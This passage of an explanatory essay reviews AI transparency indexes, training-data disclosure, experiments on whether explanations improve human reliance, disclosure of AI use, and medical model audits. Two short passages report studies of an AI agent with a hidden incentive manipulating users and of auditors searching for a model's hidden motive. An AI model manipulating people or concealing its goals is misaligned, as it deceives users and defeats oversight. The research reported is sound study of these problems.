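The team contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part and received no score. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could reply with corrections or further information. These exchanges raised scores by almost ten points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer.

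For the six companies that wrote no report, the team also used an AI agent to search the same sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. The researchers had spent weeks on this and knew exactly what they were looking for, so much of what companies publish is evidently hard to find, and an ordinary user has little chance of finding it.

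### What the scores show

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score any company has received. The image-generation company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI tied for last that year with 14.

Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, including its size, its mix of languages and whether outsiders can inspect it. They earned 15% of the available points for these properties, compared with 26% for computing power and 25% for data on how people use the models. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. They scored much higher on their rules for users, at 69%, and all 13 published which uses they permit and prohibit. Such rules are easy to publish and can help a company in a dispute with a customer.

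The results on testing bear most directly on reliability. Twelve companies published measurements of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others repeat them. None disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a reader cannot tell whether a model solved the questions or had already seen the answers. Only four companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only three published evidence that their safeguards work.

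Wan and colleagues attribute secrecy about data partly to copyright lawsuits, and secrecy about computing power to competition. These pressures cannot be the whole explanation, because IBM earned all 34 points for inputs. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk of any model they build into their products, so they have reason to ask about it. IBM may also have had less to protect. It reported a total cost of about $10 million for the Granite model it described, and Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. IBM's score therefore doesn't show how much the same disclosure would harm a company at the frontier.

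The team had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, so the latest scores are for models that were the companies' flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

### Did companies become less open?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest edition, in which the average score fell 17 points. That fall may not show the decline described in the title, because the team scored a different set of companies in 2025 and used different indicators. Nine companies appear in both years.

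| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index team |

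The average for these nine fell six points, from about 55 to 49. The other 11 points of the reported fall come from changes in which developers were on the list. Five developers that had averaged a little over 60 in 2024 dropped out, and four newcomers that averaged 21.5 joined.

Scores also differ by who writes the report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and those that left the job to the team averaged 25. Some of that gap arises because a company can put new facts into its own report, whereas researchers can only find what is already public. Some is probably because secretive companies are less willing to write one. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as its weights or a log of changes. The companies that wrote reports still scored higher on those indicators, 4.6 points to 3.5, but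 the gap was much smaller.

All nine returning companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The average score of the other seven fell by only two points, from 56 to 54, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset losses at the other five.

Even that comparison is inexact, because the team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier ones and wrote 55 new ones. It also made several stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as requiring only the five largest data sources instead of all of them. The changes probably lowered scores overall, but nobody has rescored the 2024 reports against the new list to find out by how much.

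The rise in 2024 has a similar problem. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but the team now asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for the information itself. Disclosure did increase, with companies making new information public on about 17 indicators each, but they did so in response to a questionnaire. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports then fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

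The better evidence of decline is in individual facts that a company gave for an older model and withheld for its replacement:

- AI21 Labs had said that it trained its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and had given figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. It gave none of these in 2025.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and described how it detects and bans people who break its rules. It stopped naming the provider, and its published account of enforcement became much thinner.
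- Meta had published a technical report on Llama 2 that set out the kinds of harmful behaviour it trained the model to avoid. It published no such report for Llama 4. It also stopped saying how many processors it had used, although it still gave their type and total running time.
- Mistral had released the weights of its earlier model and kept those of Medium 3 private.

The information the companies published about their old models is still available, but the same facts about the models now in use are not. The nine companies' scores moved in different directions, and the losses at Meta, OpenAI and Mistral are too large and too specific for new scoring rules to be the only cause. The evidence for a 17-point decline across the industry is much weaker.

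Companies have at least become more explicit about refusing to disclose information. Anthropic gave the same response for 27 indicators, stating that the information was proprietary. In earlier editions, companies often left such answers blank.

### Open weights and closed data

A developer that releases a model's weights lets anyone run, test and alter the model without asking permission. Outside researchers can also study the model's internal workings, which requires access to its activations. But the weights do not include a list of the training data, and a company can publish either one without the other.

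In the 2025 Index, the five developers with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. IBM accounts for most of that gap, since the other four open-weight developers averaged 39. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are far better known, averaged 30. Writer, which keeps its weights closed, scored 72. IBM earned all five points on the properties of training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one, for stating how much data they used, and AI21 Labs earned none.

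More recent releases follow the same pattern. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative expects of open-source AI. The initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for enough detail that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system, but doesn't require the data itself.

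Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Full release is therefore possible, at least for a publicly funded body with no product to protect.

Published data can also be badly documented. MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* describes an audit that traced the origins of datasets shared among developers. More than 70% of the datasets omitted some licensing information, and about half had errors in the licensing information they gave. A developer who trained on such a dataset and repeated its description in good faith would spread the errors. Researchers have proposed many tools for documenting datasets. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026) reviews 59 academic papers on these tools and examines whether the way the tools' creators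 think about documentation has held back adoption.

### What was used, and why

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that even a complete list of what a training dataset contains reveals little about why someone included the data or how anyone could contest the choice. Orr's example is web crawlers, the programs that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use to collect pages. The companies do not disclose how their crawlers discover pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawling has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A company could truthfully report that it used "public web pages" without disclosing how its crawler chose them.

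Orr's objection draws on interviews with dataset builders, which he and Kate Crawford report in *The social construction of datasets* (2024). They describe the work as messy and contingent. Their interviewees had limited resources, relied on shortcuts to compile data and judge its quality, and were ambivalent about who should be responsible for the result. Documentation written afterwards tends to present this work as an orderly sequence of steps, which hides the points where someone could have decided differently.

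Datasheets begin with why the dataset exists, but the purpose of a whole dataset does not explain each choice made in building it. Suppose a bank dropped every loan applicant with less than two years at one address because their files were often incomplete. A list of data would give the number of loans and the years they cover. A record of the decision would add that the bank made this exclusion, who approved it, what alternatives they considered and whether anyone checked whom it would remove. The exclusion would probably remove recent immigrants and young renters. A regulator with that record could ask whether incomplete files justified leaving these applicants out, and the engineers could test the effect of putting them back.

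The bank would write its own reasons and could make them flattering. Notes that staff date and file when they make each decision are harder to polish than a summary written for publication. The notes would also be long, and more useful to an auditor or regulator than to the applicant.

Companies do not yet adequately disclose what data they train their models on. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, find that current policies on data disclosure often fall short of their aims. For example, OpenAI's statement under California's training-data law lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, which covers nearly every kind of data a company could have. As Orr points out, the statement does not tell copyright holders whether the company used their work. A searchable list of titles would let a novelist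 check whether a model was trained on her books, without the company having to explain its reasons.

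## Do explanations help people trust AI when they should?

Most of the ordinary users in Smith and colleagues' survey did not know about model cards. Users are more likely to see an explanation beside the model's answer, such as a chart of the inputs that most affected it or a paragraph of reasons. Designers hope this will lead users to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Many experiments have tested explanations, but a good number of them measured something easier to measure than whether users do this.

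### Felt trust and actual reliance

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the system. Their ratings measure how much trust they feel, which can be high even when the model is often wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. To find that out, researchers need trials where the model is right and trials where it is wrong, with a known correct answer for each.

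Suppose a bank tests its loan officers on 100 old applications whose outcomes it knows. The model recommends approval or refusal and is right on 70 of them. One group of officers sees only the recommendation, and another also sees an explanation. The figures here are invented:

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (70 cases) | 50 | 60 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (30 cases) | 12 | 22 |
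| Total agreement with the model | 62 | 82 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 68 |

There are only two options, so an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. The first group therefore gets 50 + 18 = 68 decisions right, and the second gets 60 + 8 = 68. Officers who see the explanation accept ten more correct recommendations but reject ten fewer wrong ones. They agree with the model far more often, and would probably report trusting it more, but they make just as many mistakes. An officer who accepted every recommendation without opening the file would get 70 right.

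In general, if the model is right on a share p of cases, and people follow it at rate a when it is right and rate b when it is wrong, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, can therefore mislead too. If a model is right 95% of the time, an explanation that raises both a and b by ten percentage points makes decisions nine points more accurate, even though people are no better at telling good advice from bad.

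Agreement also doesn't always show reliance, since an officer who would have refused the applicant anyway has not relied on the model. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore made a decision before seeing the model's advice and could then change it. This lets researchers look only at cases where the first decision differed from the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch when the model is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their decision when the model is wrong. A good explanation would raise at least one of these without lowering the other.

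He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, ran a loan experiment of this kind with 306 people, and the results resemble those in the invented table. Each participant judged ten applications with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. One group saw only the model's recommendations. The other four groups could also explore SHAP values, counterfactuals and three other kinds of explanation, through a dashboard or one of three chat interfaces. Explanations raised agreement with the model from 74% to between 85% and 89%. Participants' accuracy was 62% without explanations and between 63% and 67% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

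With explanations, one reliance measure rose and the other fell. People who started out wrong switched to the model's correct answer 48% to 60% of the time with explanations, compared with 35% without them, though only one of the four interfaces made a clear difference. When the model's advice was wrong, people who started out right kept their answer only 11% to 29% of the time with explanations, compared with 57% without them. The lowest figure came from the group whose chat interface ran on a language model. That group's picks for the most important inputs also matched the advising model's ranking least well. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who can explore a system's reasons overestimate how well they understand it.

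### What happens across many experiments

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies of explainability and felt trust and found a correlation of about 0.20, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would produce. Atf and Lewis count 30 of the studies as using qualitative methods such as interviews, even though their protocol excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, so it is unclear what some of the correlations measure. One case they cite suggests that trust also depends on who built a tool. Residents of a Vienna district helped design a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation did little to sway them, and they trusted the tool largely because researchers had built it and not a company.

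Even a precise measure of how much people feel they trust AI would not show whether they trust the right models. Studies of performance come closer to answering that question. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI: −0.39 to −0.07).

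That average combines gains and losses. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, for example, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's opinion over their own.

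Experiments that included explanations did not have significantly better or worse results than those without them. This is only indirect evidence about explanations, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, models and participants. A fairer comparison is between people in the same experiment who saw the AI's advice with an explanation and those who saw the advice alone.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled comparisons of task performance from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations performed much better than people given no help (g = 0.52), but most of that gain came from the advice. Adding explanations to the advice improved performance by only g = 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people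 given the advice alone, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

The true effect may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, using criteria such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they had published their plans in advance. The benefit was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it could easily be due to chance. Differences between kinds of explanation were also within the range of chance. The benefit was 0.11 for explanations that weigh the inputs, 0.07 for similar past examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

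So explanations have done little for performance on average, at least in classification tasks with a right answer. The averages don't show why, but people may have ignored the explanations, or followed the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, as in the loan experiment.

### Finding out who was right

Loan officers who never learn which loans defaulted have little chance to work out when a model's explanations are a warning sign. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that much of the research has put participants in this position. They reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included any condition with feedback.

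Feedback seemed to matter a great deal when people also saw explanations. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people saw explanations but got no feedback (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11), and tended to do better when they got both (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that explanations don't matter may therefore be an average of a harmful effect and a helpful one.

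This is a plausible reply to the pessimistic results, but the evidence for it is a correlation across studies. No experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen easier tasks, or tasks with more useful clues, and those choices could have produced the gains. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each feature that Vaccaro's team recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the result held, but they could not adjust for unrecorded features. The encouraging figure also rests on only 24 of the 370 results, and its interval includes zero.

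If Berger and colleagues are right, lending is a hard setting for explanations. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. A bank could partly make up for this by training officers on old loans with known outcomes.

Making people think before they see the answer may also help. Raees and Papangelis list several methods that improved reliance in the experiments they reviewed, including second opinions and cognitive forcing, which requires users to engage with a case before they can accept the advice. Explanations that weigh the inputs or show similar examples mostly had no effect. But in 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were novices at the task, often crowd workers with little at stake. A loan officer who is accountable for bad loans might read an explanation more critically, or might be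 too busy to read it.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of inputs and weights into a fluent paragraph, which most people find easier to read than a chart. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such paragraphs improve decisions. They asked 320 people to predict from short tables of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

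None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation and, to a lesser extent, a persuasive one. Much of this increase came on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and raised agreement less, perhaps because readers found them overdone. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation beat the model's accuracy, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive or extremely persuasive one, though this difference could be due to chance.

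Every participant in this experiment learned after each decision whether it was correct, so feedback is evidently not always enough to make explanations useful. Twenty decisions and six practice rounds may have been too few to learn from, or there may have been little to learn. A paragraph about a student's absences and study time can make a prediction sound reasonable, but it gives readers almost nothing to help them tell if that prediction is wrong.

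Explanations helped much more on logic problems. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 had answered exactly six correctly. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, less than the 60% they would have scored by copying every answer. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right.

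| What students saw with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who had the AI's explanations relied on it more appropriately, accepting more of its right answers and correcting more of its wrong ones. They still missed more than half of its mistakes, and the size of the gain is uncertain because each group had only 20 students. The students' trust ratings were a poor guide to these results. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of support, and on average students rated the probabilities as more trustworthy than the expert's explanations,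 even though they scored better with the latter.

The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence didn't change when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation.

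Cohen and colleagues caution that the two kinds of task differed in several ways, including which model wrote the explanations and how good those explanations were. An explanation may help when it makes an answer easier to check than to work out, which would fit all of these results. Someone reading an argument about a logic problem can compare each step with the question and may notice the step that fails. A verbal account of a visual pattern takes more effort to check, and a prediction about a stranger's income can't be checked at all from the facts in the table. If so, an explanation can help even if it is not faithful to the model's calculation, because the reader is testing the argument rather than the model.

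A loan officer cannot check whether an applicant will default, but if the AI's explanation mentions an unpaid debt, she can check whether the debt is really the applicant's. Experiments that use data without mistakes like a misattributed debt may therefore underestimate how much explanations can help in a real office.

The models in these experiments were also weaker than the ones people use now. As models improve, following them blindly will produce better results, so explanations that only make people agree with the model more often will appear to work. Errors will be rarer, but people used to good advice may be less likely to catch them.

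### Telling people that someone used AI

Disclosing only that AI was used can reduce trust in the person who discloses it. In 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), more than 5,000 participants trusted people who disclosed using AI, such as professors, job applicants or managers, less than those who did not. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust dropped by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed using AI 20% less.

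Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. Participants who often used AI also had less trust in people who disclosed using it. *LLM or Human?* (2026), summarising the same experiments, notes that the decline was smaller among people with favourable views of the technology. Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use.

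In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use can lower trust. They analysed written interviews and then ran an experiment with short invented scenarios. Their results fit a sequence in which disclosure makes a person's way of working seem unusual, which makes the person seem less committed to the job and then less authentic. None of these judgements is about the quality of the work.

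Other studies report more mixed results. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) describes similar penalties in news but effects in both directions in advertising, and notes that the evidence comes only from American, Dutch and British samples. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 news readers and found that trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed. Both short and detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more often. The increase in checking is arguably the more useful result, because it can help readers find out whether a story deserves their trust.

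Disclosure can even raise trust if readers already suspect AI use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues with summaries of research papers. Without disclosure, readers speculated about who or what had written the text. Disclosure ended the speculation and made the text seem more trustworthy. Its effect may depend on what people would otherwise assume, and they are likely to assume AI use more often as it spreads. Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, say it is unclear whether the trust penalty for disclosure will fade.

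### When trust ought to fall

People should trust a person or their work less when a disclosure gives them good reason to. If AI grading is less accurate than the professor's, students should trust the grades less once they know AI was used. If it is equally accurate, they have no reason to doubt the grades, though they may still object if the university had promised them a professor's personal attention. A client who paid a designer for original work has a similar complaint, however good the picture is. Schilke and Reimann's experiments show that trust falls, but they can't show whether it falls by the right amount, because that depends on how good the work was and what the person had promised.

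The penalty also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. A designer who expects to lose trust by disclosing, and thinks nobody will find out otherwise, does better by keeping quiet. Clients would then distrust the honest designers and go on trusting those who hid their use of AI. A rule requiring disclosure would remove this advantage only if someone could detect violations. Schilke and Reimann note that there is no consensus on whether organisations should make disclosure mandatory or voluntary.

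The case for lower trust is much clearer when the AI is working against the user. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants dealt with an AI agent that had a hidden incentive and used manipulative tactics. Some of them saw an interface that exposed the tactics. They rated the agent's good intentions lower (an average of 3.51, compared with 5.02 among the others), and the agent changed their beliefs less. They still rated its advice lower than the others did after the researchers had told everyone about the hidden incentive.

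Participants in both groups also trusted AI in general less afterward, which may be too broad a reaction to one bad agent. A warning system for manipulation, like an explanation, needs to be tested with honest agents as well as manipulative ones, because an interface that made people distrust both would protect them from bad advice but also lead them to reject good advice.

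## Does openness make AI models more reliable?

Showing people a model's explanations does little, on average, to help them catch its mistakes, but openness could still lead someone to repair the model or keep people from using it where it fails. Developers who can follow a model's calculation may notice a wrong rule and correct it. Outsiders who know how a company tested its model can repeat the test, and may get a different result. Researchers with the code and data may find that the test answers leaked into the training data. Users who know a model's limits can avoid using it beyond them. The best-documented cases of all four come from medicine and science, and several are now old.

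### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tried to cut hospital costs by predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best on the usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of records, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.77.

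The project also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the records did show this pattern. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

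Test accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a low risk score for an asthmatic patient was correct in those records. A bank could make the same mistake if its staff had phoned the riskiest borrowers every month and a model learned that such borrowers rarely default.

The team knew ways to repair the neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but decided not to use it because they could not tell what else it had learned. If doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

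Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of interpretable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ sets the baseline risk, each fᵢ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. A doctor can look at any curve and redraw or delete it. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the best of the less readable methods in the comparison. It had learned the asthma pattern too. It also gave lower risk scores to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

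This is good evidence for Rudin's view that interpretable models suit data in tables. Reading a model shows what it has learned, but someone still has to judge whether that is wrong. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early treatment explained the chest-pain pattern, but wanted to investigate before editing the model. Models also get harder to read as they grow. Their model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days had more than 4,000 terms, and they discussed the top six for each of three patients.

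The benefit came from developers and doctors being able to read the pneumonia model. Nobody outside the project had to see it, so a company could get the same benefit while keeping its model secret.

### Can people find a planted fault?

Developers often rely on post-hoc explanations to look for faults in models they can't read. Researchers have tested this by planting a fault and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

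In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on birds that all appeared against sky and dogs that all appeared against bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted scenes without animals with 97% accuracy. Explanations that highlight the influential parts of an image correctly highlighted the background. They were much less useful when the researchers introduced a different fault by mislabelling 10% of the training images, because the highlights for a mislabelled image looked much like those for the same image with the right label.

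The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw images, predictions and highlights, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Models trained on wrong labels got median ratings of 1 or 2, but people rejected them mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 or 3. Many participants noticed that its highlights fell in the wrong place, but some still recommended it.

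The researchers in that experiment knew which fault to look for when they judged the highlights, but a developer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore warned only some of their 200 participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). About half had trained a model before. The table gives the participants' median ratings.

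| What participants saw with the predictions | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but without a warning no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected it. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, so people can use them to confirm only flaws they already suspect. People who saw influential training images gave the sound and faulty models the same rating.

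The team also ran tests without participants, using X-rays of children's hands. They added a hospital tag to the images in the pre-puberty group so that a model would learn to rely on it. The highlights usually fell on the tag when the model used it, but they also often fell there when a sound model ignored it. A developer who trusted the highlights might waste time fixing a fault that did not exist. A blurred background was much harder to detect than a tag, even for someone looking for it.

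Later work is a little more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown faults of this kind, and proposes a way to score how well different types of explanation do so. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) planted a fault, as Adebayo's team did, and found that the explanation method that did best on its faithfulness tests was also the most promising for revealing the fault. Developers could use such tests to choose a method. Neither result shows that a person with no idea what is wrong would find the fault.

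Tests on language models had similar results. In Anthropic's auditing game, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text helped auditors find a hidden motive, but they still failed in most attempts. The pneumonia model's readable rules did better in one respect, because they exposed a problem nobody had thought to look for. None of these experiments compares the two approaches on the same fault, but I expect a list of everything a model has learned to be a better place to search for faults than a highlight on one image.

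### A sepsis alarm and two outside tests

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells a proprietary model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. More than half of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's records software in 2021, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the sepsis model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

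*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It found an area under the curve of 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. Doctors had already started antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of those 843.

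In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why his team's results differed from Epic's. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out alerts issued after a clinician had acted. The original model also took antibiotic orders as an input, so it could do well on Epic's test partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

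The hospital could run the test without Epic's code because, as a customer, it had the model's scores, and it knew what had happened to its patients. It needed Epic's published figure to see the discrepancy and Epic's definition of sepsis to understand it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that results from outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, so the hospital's 0.63 does not describe the model's accuracy everywhere.

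Epic released a second version in 2022, a different type of model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Epic trained it on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. That addresses one of the main criticisms from Michigan, though the timing alone doesn't show that the criticism prompted the change.

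For several years hospitals had little independent evidence about the new version of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Then Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic as the source for the company's own accuracy figures.

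| Version | Epic's AUC | Outside AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| First, rerun on the patients in the 2026 study | – | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time the outside test supported the developer. It also showed how many false alarms to expect, which the AUC does not measure. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, the model would flag about 25 of those patients, along with roughly 163 of the 959 who did not have sepsis. Only 13% of flagged patients would have it. Across the four systems, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

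The new accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the model, so a large effect is less likely. All four systems had tuned the model to their own records, so the results may not hold for a hospital that skips this step.

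The second version outperformed the first at every site. Even so, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, which shows that publishing a bad test result doesn't guarantee that hospitals will replace the software.

### When the test answers leak into training

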